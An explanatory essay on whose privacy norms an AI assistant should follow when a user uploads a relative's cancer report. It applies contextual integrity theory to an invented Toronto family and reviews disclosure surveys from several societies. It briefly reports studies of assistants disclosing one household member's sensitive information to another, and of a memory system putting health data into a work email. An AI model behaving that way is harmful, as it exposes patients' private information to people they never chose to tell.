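# Whose privacy norms should an AI assistant follow with family health information?

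## The problem and an example

Many people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to make sense of symptoms, test results and doctors' letters, and some of those letters are about another family member. The assistant then has medical information about someone who may never have used it, and a relative may ask it to explain, reword, pass on or withhold that information. Families and societies disagree about who should hear such news first. In some places a doctor tells the patient, who decides which relatives to tell, while in others the relatives hear first and decide what the patient learns. The same assistant serves both kinds of family, and for some requests it cannot follow both norms.

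### An invented case

In an invented example, a woman who grew up in Toronto lives there with her father, who is 71 and comes from Nanjing. He brings home a pathology report in English, which he does not read. She photographs it with the family tablet and uploads the picture to an AI assistant. The diagnosis is stage III stomach cancer, which is advanced but has not spread to distant organs. She asks the assistant to translate the report into Chinese for him without the word "cancer". Her brother in Nanjing asks her for a copy. Later her father picks up the same tablet and asks the assistant what the report says.

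Nothing suggests that the father is confused or unable to decide for himself. But as in most such cases, the assistant can't tell whether he has ever said how much he wants to know or has named anyone to decide for him.

Because of one photograph, the assistant must decide separately whether to help the daughter understand the report, whether to help her withhold the diagnosis, and how to answer the father.

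Helping her understand it is easy. She already has the page. Her father brought it home to a household where she is the one who reads English, and an explanation of "stage III", or a list of questions for the surgeon, brings no new person into the matter. Someone who thinks the patient should hear first has no quarrel with a daughter understanding a document that her father relies on her to read. Someone who thinks the family should hear first expects her to understand it. An assistant that turned evasive because the name on the report was not hers would fail her and protect nobody. (If she had taken the paper from a locked drawer there would be something to object to, but the objection would be to how she got it.)

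Leaving out the word is different because the assistant would be writing the text from which the father learns about his own health, and omitting the main fact. One view is that this deceives a patient, and another is that a decent daughter would do this for an old man facing bad news, with the assistant only interpreting for her. Careful wording can't satisfy both views, because the father will either be able to tell from the translation that he has cancer or not.

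The same conflict arises when the father asks about his diagnosis. A full answer would undo the arrangement his daughter is trying to make, while a vague one would withhold his diagnosis after he has directly asked for it. The right answer also depends on whether the assistant can tell that he is the one asking.

The brother sent his message to his sister, so it is up to her to answer. The assistant becomes involved only if she tells it to send him the file. The two views would then conflict again over whether the father or his children decide who else may know.

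### Patient and user, norm, preference and law

The *patient* is the person the health information is about, whether or not they ever use the assistant. The *user* is whoever is currently giving the assistant instructions. In the invented case, the father is the patient throughout, and the user is first his daughter and later the father himself.

*Patient-led disclosure* means telling the patient first and letting the patient decide who else learns. *Family-led disclosure* means telling relatives first and letting them decide whether, when and how the patient learns. Under either practice, the patient may or may not learn everything. In family-led disclosure, the relatives may tell the patient everything a week later, in gentler words. In patient-led disclosure, the patient may prefer not to hear the details and ask the doctors to talk to his daughter.

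A *norm* is an expectation that members of a group share and hold one another to. A *preference* is what one person wants. A *law* is a rule that a state enforces. These can conflict. The father's old neighbours in Nanjing might expect the children to hear first, he might want to know everything, and the law where the hospital is might entitle him to the report regardless of what anyone expects or wants. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy is preserved when information moves in keeping with the norms of its setting, is about norms in this sense, not individual preferences.

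People cannot always tell their group's norms from their own preferences. For *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in Korea who share chatbot accounts and interviewed 36. When asked about the rules of their shared account, one respondent gave a rule against looking in other people's folders and added that it was "just my own idea". An account owner who had never typed anything personal into ChatGPT assumed that the others did not either. The daughter may likewise believe that her family has a rule against saying the word to the patient, when nobody, including her father, has ever agreed to such a rule.

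### Why culture is not nationality, language or ethnicity

A person's nationality, language or ethnicity may be a clue to the norms they follow, but a weak one. Culture consists of norms and habits that people pick up from those they live among, and they keep acquiring and dropping them all their lives. Nationality is a legal status, a language is something a person can speak, and ethnicity is a matter of descent and self-identification. The father, the daughter and the brother share an ethnicity and a family, but they may hold three different views on who should hear about a tumour. A request for a Chinese translation could as easily come from Singapore or Vancouver as from Nanjing.

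Even people who share a country, a language and a household can disagree about privacy. Song and colleagues interviewed a married couple who shared an account. One spouse thought it was fine to look at the other's chats, while the other insisted on privacy even between husband and wife. This is only one couple, and they disagreed about chat histories rather than diagnoses.

Statistics by country can lead people to credit a national custom for a pattern it doesn't explain. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined ChatGPT histories that 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated for research. They attribute Pakistan's low rate of highly sensitive health disclosures to a custom of keeping health matters within the family. But in their own figures, such disclosures appear in 3.2% of Pakistani conversations, 3.2% of Indian ones, 3.4% of Nigerian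 ones and 5.5% of Brazilian ones. A custom peculiar to Pakistan cannot explain a rate that is about the same in India and Nigeria.

### How assistants come to hold relatives' health information

More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The figure was 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Microsoft says its products handle 50 million health queries a day, Healthcare Dive reports.

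Most of these questions are about the person typing. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 Copilot conversations from January 2026, about 22% of them from the United States and 45% in English. Among conversations about symptoms or existing conditions, one in seven concerned someone else. According to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, typical subjects are an ageing parent's medication and a partner's test results, and people asking for others more often want clinical language put into plain words. The daughter's first need is therefore ordinary.

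Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used the same pool of donated histories as Zaman and Hoque and found that women asked most of these questions. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. The figures were 9% and 4% in Pakistan, 6% and 1% in Brazil, and 3% for both in India. The donors were paid volunteers from a crowd-work website, so they are not representative of their countries. Both research teams also relied on an AI classifier to judge from the text whose health was at issue. When a user pastes in a lab result without saying whose it is, the classifier has little evidence to use, so the true share of questions about relatives could well be higher.

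The most obvious way health information reaches an assistant is that a user types or uploads it. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in about 21% of 179,057 conversations. That measure is broad, since nearly two thirds of the information was either background, such as an age or occupation given to frame a health question, or talk of diet, sleep and exercise. About 16% described active symptoms, and 632 conversations contained a medical record number or something equally identifying, of the kind often printed at the top of a pathology report. Only one of the 1,057 people who donated conversations was 65 or older, so people of the father's age hardly appear in these data as users. If they appear at all, it is mostly because someone younger asked about them.

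Assistants receive information about non-users from more than uploaded papers. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes how emails, messages, calendars and photographs give an assistant information about the user's friends and relatives, who do not use it themselves.

Since July 2026, users in the United States have also been able to link hospital records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. OpenAI intends this for a user's own records. *Health in ChatGPT* instructs users to keep anyone else's in a separate account, or in a separate project with its own memory and uploaded files. Relatives' information can still enter the user's own account, because the health profile has a place for family history and a user can ask ChatGPT to add a condition to it. An American daughter would have good medical reason to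 add her father's cancer, and his diagnosis would then be stored as information about her. Once connected, the data can inform answers anywhere in ChatGPT. In early testing, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the dedicated health area, and OpenAI concluded that a separate space was an unnecessary step. By contrast, information from Microsoft's Copilot Health does not flow back into the general assistant, a Microsoft executive told Healthcare Dive.

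ChatGPT can also act through other connected services. Before it takes an action that could disclose health information, safeguards check that the sharing matches the user's request, and for some sensitive actions it may ask the user to confirm. If the daughter asks it to send the report to her brother, sending it matches her request, and OpenAI describes no step at which the patient can approve or object.

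Memory is a less visible route. Assistants keep notes from past conversations and draw on them later. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 such notes in the donated data. They found health information in 41% of the notes and classed over 95% of all the notes as saved without any instruction from the user. They looked for instructions by searching the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember this", so they would have missed instructions worded differently, and the notes came from an older version of the feature. The newer version, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, builds memories in the background from many conversations, without needing explicit requests. Users can turn memory off or open a temporary chat that leaves no memories, but a daughter who has just read the word "carcinoma" is unlikely to think of doing so.

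Finally, families share accounts, although OpenAI restricts each account to the person who created it. In the Korean survey, family members were the most common co-users, named by 45% of respondents, and 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted to having looked at other people's chats. The survey shows what happens once people share, but not how common sharing is, because Song and colleagues recruited people who already shared, largely through their own contacts and university forums. A family can keep two accounts on one tablet, but chats, memory and files are then tied to whichever account is active, and OpenAI leaves it to the user to check. One interviewee remarked that the one-line titles of other people's conversations keep appearing on the screen, so the father may get his answer from the title of his daughter's chat about the report, without asking.

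### How an assistant differs from a doctor

Much of the thinking about who should hear a diagnosis has doctors in mind, and an assistant is in a different position.

A doctor breaking bad news can ask the patient how much he wants to hear, watch how he takes it, and see him again next week. The assistant cannot examine anyone and has only a photograph and whatever the user types. Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that what the user types may be less accurate or complete when the user is asking about a dependent. OpenAI does not intend its health feature for diagnosis or treatment.

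An assistant also has no established duty of confidence. Zaman and Hoque contrast a medical consultation, protected by doctor–patient confidentiality, with a chat that passes through a company's logs and memory systems. The chat's main protection is the company's own policy. A critic at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, objected in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that each company sets its own rules for collecting, using and sharing health data. Such rules can change quickly. At the July launch OpenAI promised not to train its models on conversations that drew on connected health records, whatever the user's settings. Its current help page still rules out training on the records themselves but allows training on those conversations if the user's settings permit it.

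An assistant often cannot tell who is typing, whereas a doctor can see the 71-year-old man in the chair. Chen and colleagues explain that the standard format for chat models puts everything people type under a single "user" role. They found studies in which assistants attached one household member's history to another, and one in which a shared voice assistant revealed one person's sensitive disclosure when someone else asked a question later in the same conversation. On the family tablet, the instruction to avoid the word "cancer" and the question about what the report says may both reach the model as the words of one user who appears to have forgotten what she read that morning.

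A doctor works in one place, under one body of law, among colleagues who know the local customs and will object if a newcomer violates them. An AI assistant is used in many countries at once. The donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan all ran on the same succession of models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. If a developer trains a model to tell every patient everything, or to defer to whichever relative is holding the tablet, it will do so in Lagos and Karachi as well as Toronto, with no local colleague there to notice. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a privacy research meeting in June 2026 at which participants used differences between Korean and American expectations to illustrate the strain that arises when a system applies one standard set of rules to everybody.

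## Describing a flow of health information with contextual integrity

If one set of privacy rules does not suit everybody, a developer needs to see exactly where two sets differ. Ordinary words can make this harder because "she leaked his diagnosis" and "she told her brother" can describe the same message, but the first implies that she did something wrong. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a more neutral way to describe a flow of information and a procedure for judging it.

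### Privacy as appropriate flow

Nissenbaum (2004) developed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with monitoring people in public, where they have hidden nothing. She argued that the leading theories of privacy could not explain this. She proposed judging each flow of information by the norms of its own setting, building on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society consists of separate spheres, each with its own standards of justice.

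Nissenbaum gives the fullest statement of the theory in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that the right to privacy is a right to live in a world where people's expectations about the flow of information are mostly met, not a right to control information about oneself or keep it from others. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she explains that she chose the word "flow" because alternatives such as "share" and "collect" carry assumptions that an analyst ought to state openly.

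In the invented case, the father's cancer diagnosis is sensitive, but that doesn't mean that the fewer people who know it, the better. The fact that the diagnosis is about him also isn't enough to show that he should control it. Patient-led disclosure is one possible rule among many, and it needs to be justified just as family-led disclosure does.

### The five parameters

An analyst describes a flow by specifying five parameters. The first three are the *sender*, the *recipient* and the *subject*, whom the information is about (here, the patient). These are people or organisations, and the analyst identifies each by role, such as surgeon, daughter or employer. The fourth is the *information type*, such as a diagnosis or an appointment time. The fifth is the *transmission principle*, the condition under which the information passes.

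Nissenbaum's examples of transmission principles include confidentiality, need, entitlement, compulsion, consent and sale. Many readers find the idea puzzling, but *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) offers a practical way to identify the principle. The researchers searched interviews with fitness tracker users for remarks of the form "this information flow is fine if...". The condition after "if" is the transmission principle. For example, one person might say that telling the brother is fine if the father agrees, while another might say that telling the father is fine if his children think he can bear it.

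Both of those conditions are forms of consent, and Nissenbaum points out that the consent may have to come from a parent or guardian rather than the subject. She also cites an American health-privacy rule under which, as she words it, patients may see their psychotherapy notes only with their psychiatrist's prior approval. So it is not unusual for a norm to make a patient's access to his own information depend on someone else, and family-led disclosure fits the template.

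If the analyst leaves a parameter blank, people will fill it in differently and reach different verdicts. Five parameters may also be too few, and Nissenbaum has become increasingly persuaded that the *use* of the information should be a sixth. The five could be identical whether the brother wants the report to consult a specialist in Nanjing or to settle an argument about the inheritance.

### What makes a norm hold

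Informational norms belong to a *context*, which in this theory means a sphere of social life such as health care, education or the family. Roles, activities and purposes make up a context, regardless of location, so the father's living room can be a medical setting while his daughter explains the report.

A norm may be written or unwritten, strict or loose, known everywhere or only locally. One sign that it exists is that people respond to a breach with surprise, shame or anger. For privacy, Nissenbaum also requires the norm to be legitimate, which depends largely on how well it serves the purposes of its context. Her short essay, also titled *Privacy in Context*, gives medical confidentiality as an example. Without it, a person with a stigmatised illness might never see a doctor, and if the illness is infectious, other people suffer too.

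### The decision procedure

The 2010 book sets out nine steps. The analyst first describes the practice as a set of information flows and identifies the prevailing context, along with any smaller context inside it, such as a teaching hospital within health care. The analyst next identifies the subjects, senders and recipients, and then the transmission principles, before looking for the established norms and noting where the practice departs from them.

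The theory presumes in favour of established norms, so any departure from them counts as a *prima facie* violation, meaning a violation unless someone can justify it. Nissenbaum defends this presumption by arguing that such norms usually represent a "settled accommodation" among people with different interests. *Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, gives a newer version of the procedure that includes the case where no norm covers the flow. They call this a lacuna, and it needs evaluation just as a breach does.

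To evaluate the practice, the analyst first considers who gains and who loses, then how it affects moral and political values such as autonomy, fairness and the distribution of power, and finally whether it serves the purposes of the context. The analyst then recommends for or against the practice. Kumar and colleagues add the option of recommending it with conditions.

A competing practice overrides an established norm if it proves morally better on this comparison. Nissenbaum's example is the rule that doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials. The rule departs from absolute confidentiality and may go against the patient's wishes. She accepts it because it serves the purposes of health care itself, and she does not see it as simply trading one person's interests against everyone else's.

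Uploading the father's report may be a lacuna, since few families have a settled expectation about showing a relative's biopsy report to an AI assistant. He gets an explanation the same evening, but a company may now hold a copy of his report, and he had no say in the settings. Understanding the diagnosis helps him get treated, but if patients came to fear that any medical paper they brought home would end up with a technology company, some might stop showing their papers to their children. On balance, the upload seems acceptable under certain conditions, for instance that the daughter crops out his name and the assistant does not keep the picture.

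### The case as information flows

The father is the subject of every flow in the table, so it lists only the other four parameters.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report comes home | Hospital | Father, as patient | Full pathology report | He is entitled to it |
| Daughter reads it | Father | Daughter, as the household's reader of English | Full report | He needs her to read it |
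| Upload | Daughter | AI company, as service provider | Photograph of the report | The company's terms of service |
| Explanation | Assistant | Daughter, as her father's helper | Meaning of the diagnosis and stage | She asks |
| Softened translation | Daughter, through the assistant | Father, as patient | Report without the word "cancer" | He learns what she approves |
| Copy to Nanjing | Daughter, perhaps through the assistant | Brother, as son | Full report | He asks her; nobody asks the father |
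| Answer on the tablet | Assistant | Father, as patient | Diagnosis | He asks |

Patient-led and family-led disclosure part ways only in the last three rows.

The assistant's own role is hard to specify. In the softened translation, it might be an interpreter, whom people expect to translate everything on the page, or a writing tool used by a daughter who is choosing her words. Its role affects how far the omission is the assistant's own act.

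### Changing one parameter at a time

Under a patient-led norm, the daughter should ask her father before giving the brother the copy he wants, but a family-led norm doesn't require this.

If the tumour were the daughter's own, the subject would change and the disagreement would disappear, because the patient herself would be deciding to tell her brother. If the hospital sent the copy rather than the daughter, the two verdicts would stay the same, but the patient-led objection would be stronger because people expect more discretion from a hospital than from a sister.

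The two sides can agree when the recipient changes. Both would accept sending the report to the father's surgeon, and both would object to sending it to his former employer. Disclosure to a workplace is plausible. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a paper on privacy harms from AI memory, describes a case in which a user shares health information for advice and the system later draws on it when drafting an email to a colleague. If the assistant mentioned the father's cancer in the daughter's email to her manager, it would violate both norms.

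Changing the information type has a milder effect. If the daughter tells her brother only that their father has a hospital appointment on Tuesday, most people on the patient-led side would not object, although a brother who knows the hospital may guess why.

The transmission principle affects these judgments most. If the father has said, "Keep your brother informed," a supporter of patient-led disclosure no longer has grounds to object to the copy, even though the people and the document are the same. The same principle matters for the softened translation. If he has told his daughter to deal with the doctors and spare him the details, leaving out the word carries out his wish, and a supporter of patient-led disclosure can accept it. If he has said he wants to know everything, that supporter must reject the omission, and even a supporter of family-led disclosure may hesitate. The photograph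 therefore lacks the most useful fact the assistant could have, which is what the father has said about being told.

A softened translation that omits "cancer" passes on less information, while one that substitutes "ulcer" passes on false information. The five parameters cover a message's subject matter but not its truth, so the objection that a translation is false doesn't fit them well. The legal scholar Lisa Austin, whom Diamantis (2025) quotes in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, warned that some wrongs involving information, such as defamation, have more precise names than a breach of contextual norms. Deceit is another such wrong, and an analyst who treats the translation only as a privacy question will miss it.

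### Where cultural difference enters

Under patient-led disclosure, a hospital may tell a relative the patient's diagnosis if the patient agrees. Under family-led disclosure, a hospital may tell the patient the diagnosis if the relatives agree. The two norms have the same subject, sender and information type, but differ in the recipient and in whose agreement the transmission principle requires.

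Patient-led and family-led norms allow different recipients because they give family members different roles. Under family-led norms, being a son gives him standing and duties in the medical setting, whereas under patient-led norms he has no standing there until the patient lets him in. A form would list him as "son" in either case, so an assistant that records only the relationship misses the role.

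Culture also affects the evaluation, because people disagree about what health care is for. Nissenbaum notes that some want doctors to respect the patient's choice, while others think doctors have a right and a duty to steer patients. She concedes that many of her examples come from the contemporary United States and that evidence from more societies would greatly strengthen the theory's empirical basis. The template can therefore describe a family-led norm, but her examples are little help in judging one.

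### Two contexts and two societies

The softened translation belongs to medicine, because a patient is receiving his test result, and to family life, because a daughter is breaking bad news to her father. In the nine steps, the analyst looks for the prevailing context and any contexts nested within it, but neither of these is nested within the other. Kumar and colleagues accept that a researcher may find several overlapping contexts, but this does not determine which should govern.

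Diamantis, a law professor, develops this point by imagining a neutral judge who applies the theory to a dispute between Google and its users. The users' side describes the search engine as something like a public library, Google describes it as a business with customers, and the judge has no rule for choosing between them. Diamantis argues that such vagueness favours whichever party is better able to promote its own description. In the household, whoever is using the tablet has that advantage. The daughter can tell the assistant that this is a family matter, and her father, who might have called it his medical record, is not there to disagree.

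The difficulty is worse when two societies are involved. Under the norms of a patient-led Toronto hospital, the softened translation is the departure that needs justifying, but under those of a family that expects the children to hear first, the departure is the assistant's frank answer to the father. The presumption protects whichever norm the analyst recorded as established. Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, calls this the problem of the prevailing norm. Her example is a library, where the profession's code requires librarians to keep readers' information strictly confidential, while an American security law passed after the September 2001 attacks lets the government see what readers borrow. Both norms are established, and evaluators with different politics will choose differently between them.

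Prégent also objects to judging a practice in one context by the norms of another, since norms get their legitimacy from the setting that shaped them. Despite this objection, a family-led norm from Nanjing can still apply in Toronto, because a father and his children keep their expectations of one another when they emigrate together. The objection applies more strongly to a hospital or an assistant that applies a norm to a family who never lived by it.

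The evaluation does not reliably settle the conflict either. Autonomy counts in favour of telling the father. But someone who thinks that healing includes protecting a frightened man from despair will understand the purposes of medicine differently, and the theory does not rank autonomy against those purposes. Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023), reporting on their project *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, concluded that more work is needed on how contexts form and how their purposes are determined.

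So the theory does not determine which context or society prevails, and a developer needs another rule for that. It does narrow the dispute, because the two norms give different results for only three of the seven flows in the table. In each of those three, the result depends on whose agreement counts.

### Does the theory favour the status quo?

Contextual integrity treats every departure from established practice as suspect, which makes it look conservative, a word Nissenbaum uses herself. Prégent reports two stronger criticisms. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel worries that the theory could justify technology that reinforces old injustices, and Austin worries that it can no longer explain what is wrong with surveillance once a society has grown used to it. For family health information, the equivalent worry is that custom may have silenced patients for generations, and that an assistant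 that follows custom will continue to silence them.

Nissenbaum replies that the presumption only starts the inquiry. In the short essay, she describes a breach as a warning signal, a reason to be suspicious of a change and examine it, after which the analyst may well embrace the change. She also grants that a seemingly settled accommodation may simply be what the powerful prefer, and she hopes an honest evaluation will expose "the tyranny of convention" in such cases.

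The reply works for new practices that conflict with old norms, but less well for old norms that nobody has challenged. Prégent observes that only a flow that departs from the norm is evaluated, which matches the glossary, where the analysis ends if a flow conforms. Where everyone expects the children to decide, a daughter who keeps a diagnosis from her father conforms to the norm, so nobody goes on to weigh his interests. Nor does anyone weigh the interests of a man who would rather not know his diagnosis when a patient-led hospital insists on telling him.

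Nissenbaum's later 2019 article offers a way to avoid this problem. She allows an analyst to map the flows and then assess interests, values and purposes directly, without first finding an older practice for comparison. She proposed this for unprecedented practices, but an analyst can also use it on very old ones. This seems safer for a norm about what patients may learn, because the patient is the person least able to object to an arrangement he doesn't know about.

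### How researchers apply the theory to language models

Researchers who test the privacy behaviour of language models often cite contextual integrity. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue that these researchers use it inadequately. They reviewed nine works against four tenets from Nissenbaum: privacy is the appropriate flow of information; appropriate flows conform to privacy norms; five parameters define a flow; and whether a norm is legitimate depends on an evaluation of interests, values and purposes.

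Most of the nine works do well only on the parameters, which seven specify in full. Eight replace the idea of appropriate flow with another measure, such as leaks of sensitive data or breaches of a regulation. All nine fail on norms because they substitute statutes, general directives such as "share minimal information", or the opinions of survey respondents and annotators. None mentions the evaluation procedure.

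The complaint about norms matters most for families like the one in Toronto. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Survey answers record what individuals prefer, which is only a starting point for finding a norm. A model that scores well against an American health statute has shown that it can apply the statute, but its score is no evidence of what the father, his children or their neighbours expect of one another.

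The criticism of the missing evaluation is a little harsh, since three of the nine research teams deliberately left the legitimacy of norms out of scope. A narrow test can still be useful if its makers describe it as narrow, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu agree that the earlier work is not obsolete. Their more basic criticism of the measurements is that language models can change their answers when a researcher rewords a question or reorders the options, and none of the nine works checked for either effect.

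They propose that experts, such as academic researchers, government representatives and industry professionals, deliberate to establish the missing norms. For norms about who hears a diagnosis, the group would also need to include patients and their relatives.

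## Who is told a serious diagnosis: evidence from different societies

Patient-led and family-led disclosure differ over whose agreement counts, and a developer choosing between them will want to know how many people hold each view. Since at least 1961, researchers have put this question to patients, relatives, doctors, nurses and shoppers, nearly always about cancer. The answers vary a good deal between these groups.

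### Four ethnic groups in Los Angeles

For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The interviewers shared the background of the people they spoke to, and every Korean American and Mexican American respondent chose to answer in Korean or Spanish. Each respondent heard about a patient whose cancer had spread to several parts of the body and whose doctor believed it was incurable. The interviewers asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the doctor should tell the family, whether the doctor should tell the patient that death was likely, and who should decide about life-support machines.

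| Group | Tell the patient the diagnosis | Tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |

The article gives the African American figure for the diagnosis as 88% in one place and 89% in another. Ethnicity was still the strongest predictor of the answers in a statistical model that also included education, income, age, religion and experience of illness.

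In every group, at least 90% thought that the doctor should tell the family, so the groups disagreed mainly about telling the patient. But the question did not mention the patient's permission. A European American who said yes may have assumed that the patient would agree, while a Korean American may have thought permission unnecessary, and the results don't distinguish between the two. In the terms of contextual integrity, the survey did not specify the transmission principle, which is where the two norms differ most.

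### Differences within a group

Blackhall and colleagues also measured *acculturation*, meaning how much people used English, followed English-language radio and television, and mixed with people outside their own ethnic group. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of the more acculturated thought the doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis, compared with 60% of the less acculturated. The higher figure is close to that of the European Americans. But acculturation made no significant difference to views on who should decide about life support. The patient was the choice of 36% of the more acculturated and 42% of the less acculturated. People may adopt some of a new society's norms but not others.

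Years of residence in the United States were a poor guide to acculturation. More than 90% of the Mexican American respondents had lived there for at least ten years, and most of those still had low acculturation scores. All the Korean Americans scored low, so the researchers could not compare more and less acculturated members of that group. The more acculturated Mexican Americans also had more money and schooling. Blackhall and colleagues treat both as signs of acculturation, but the figures would look much the same if schooling itself changed people's views.

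Views also differed by age and income within some groups. Among Korean Americans aged 81 or over, 25% favoured telling the patient the diagnosis, compared with 52% of younger respondents. Among Mexican Americans, the figures were 45% and 69%. Of the minority of Mexican Americans with an income of at least $10,000 a year, 93% favoured telling the patient, a higher share than among European Americans as a whole. Neither age nor income made a difference among European American and African American respondents.

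Neighbouring countries can differ as well. Hira, Palnati and Bhakta (2025), in *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care*, describe a survey of doctors who care for seriously ill people in Japan (505), Taiwan (207) and Korea (211). The Japanese and Taiwanese doctors favoured telling the patient first, while the Korean doctors favoured telling the family first. An assistant with a single "East Asian" setting would conflict with doctors' preferences either in Korea or in Japan and Taiwan.

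Family-led disclosure also occurs outside Asia. In the early 1990s, according to studies that Blackhall and colleagues cite, doctors in Spain, France and Eastern Europe rarely told cancer patients their diagnosis and usually told the family, and only a third of people surveyed in Greece thought that patients should hear the truth about a terminal illness.

### When the objection is to saying it

Among the Navajo, a Native American people, some object more to discussing serious illness at all than to who is told about it. Carrese and Rhodes interviewed 34 Navajo men and women, eight of whom worked in biomedical health care. According to a summary of their study in Health Progress' *Trends and Ideas* (1995), the Navajo believe that thought and language shape reality, so healing requires people to think and speak positively. The researchers asked 22 of the interviewees about advance directives,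 documents in which people set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Three found the idea somewhat acceptable, and ten refused to discuss it because they thought it too dangerous.

Telling the relatives first might not meet this objection, since the doctor would still have to say the bad news aloud to someone. If a patient who is alone asks an assistant about an operation, a list of ways it could go wrong might still cause offence.

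Carrese and Rhodes describe their interviewees' outlook as more traditional but widely held, and add that some Navajo may be comfortable with frank talk about risks or even expect it. The interviewees who worked for the Indian Health Service, the federal health agency for Native Americans, lived among people with the traditional outlook but held the professional norm. They thought that staff had to find some way to raise subjects such as living wills with every patient.

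### How relatives in Jiangsu manage the news

Percentages give little information about what relatives do once they know the diagnosis. For *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 relatives of adult cancer patients at five large hospitals in Jiangsu, China. More than half were spouses and 12 were sons or daughters. Each interview lasted one to three hours.

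The relatives usually conferred among themselves first. They looked for information, judged how well the patient would cope, and deferred to whoever had authority in the family. One family followed an eldest uncle who was firmly against telling the grandmother, and the relative paying most of the bills agreed with him. Another followed an eldest sister, who decided that their mother should know. One woman told her husband, a schoolteacher, about his diagnosis partly because he made the family's decisions. So deferring to authority can also lead families to tell the patient, particularly when the patient holds that authority.

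The families then negotiated with the doctors. Many doctors argued that the patient had a right to know, or wanted to explain the diagnosis before an operation, while the family wanted to wait. Most relatives said that the doctors generally respected the family's choice in the end. Some families and doctors agreed on what each would say, so the patient would not hear two different stories.

When the relatives first spoke to the patient, they hid their own distress and chose milder words. They called cancer a lump that needed further examination or an inflammation to keep an eye on, and described chemotherapy as medicine to help the body recover. One family asked the doctor to say "lump" too, because the patient trusted the doctor more. The Toronto daughter is at the same stage, and her request for a translation without the word "cancer" asks the assistant to do what that family asked of the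 doctor.

After that, the relatives kept changing the plan. Some told the patient more as treatment succeeded. One family waited until their mother was recovering at home after surgery. If the cancer returned, the relatives had to explain new treatment without naming the disease, which became harder each time. One father died ten months after his diagnosis, and his children never told him what the doctor had said. Another family took their father home for the New Year and gradually told him the truth.

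Patients' suspicions also forced changes. One mother walked into the consulting room and asked the doctor what was wrong with her, and the doctor called her child in. A father searched his symptoms online and concluded that he might have cancer, and then his family no longer knew whether to tell him directly. The Toronto father's question to the tablet is the same kind of event, which even families who have been concealing a diagnosis treat as a reason to reconsider.

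Accounts from elsewhere in China are similar. *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice*, a study in two northern megacities, describes a doctor who seats the patient out of earshot before talking to the relatives. Most of the staff interviewed would tell the family first, and would not tell the patient if they were unsure whether the family wanted them to. Families disclosed more when the patient had nearly guessed the truth, or when knowing would make the patient cooperate with treatment. Doctors might resist a family's wishes if secrecy endangered the patient by leading them to refuse treatment. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) surveyed 180 doctors in Shandong for *To Tell or Not* and also found that patients often did not learn that they had cancer.

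The Jiangsu interviews have gaps that matter for the Toronto case. None of the patients was older than 63, whereas the father is 71, and Hu and colleagues warn that relatives who found disclosure hardest may not have taken part. The researchers also did not interview any patients for this part of their project. They want Chinese practice to move towards telling the patient first, a preference worth bearing in mind when interpreting what the relatives said.

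### What patients want and what relatives want

Hu and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) that pooled studies from mainland China. In six studies with 1,692 patients, 89.6% wanted to know their diagnosis. In five studies with 1,156 relatives, 50% had chosen to conceal the diagnosis. Results varied widely across studies, and the margin of error on the relatives' figure runs from about 33% to 67%. The first figure also measures what patients wanted, while the second measures what relatives did, and the relatives who concealed a diagnosis may not be related to the patients who wanted to know theirs.

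*To Tell or Not to Tell* (Ghoshal, Salins and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 250 newly diagnosed patients and 250 family caregivers on their first visit to a large cancer hospital in Mumbai, before they saw a doctor. Among the patients, 81.2% wanted to know the name of the illness in full, but only 34.0% of the caregivers wanted their patient to know it. For the expected length of survival, the figures were 72.8% of patients and 8.8% of caregivers. The gap was smaller for the side effects of treatment, at 92.8% and 65.2%.

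The researchers tried to recruit the two groups from different families, so they could not count how often patients disagreed with their own relatives. If the same percentages held within families, at least 47 in every 100 patients would want to hear the name of the illness while their relative opposed full disclosure (81.2 minus 34.0). The true gap could be larger or smaller, because some families stopped patients from taking part and the researchers never learned what those patients wanted.

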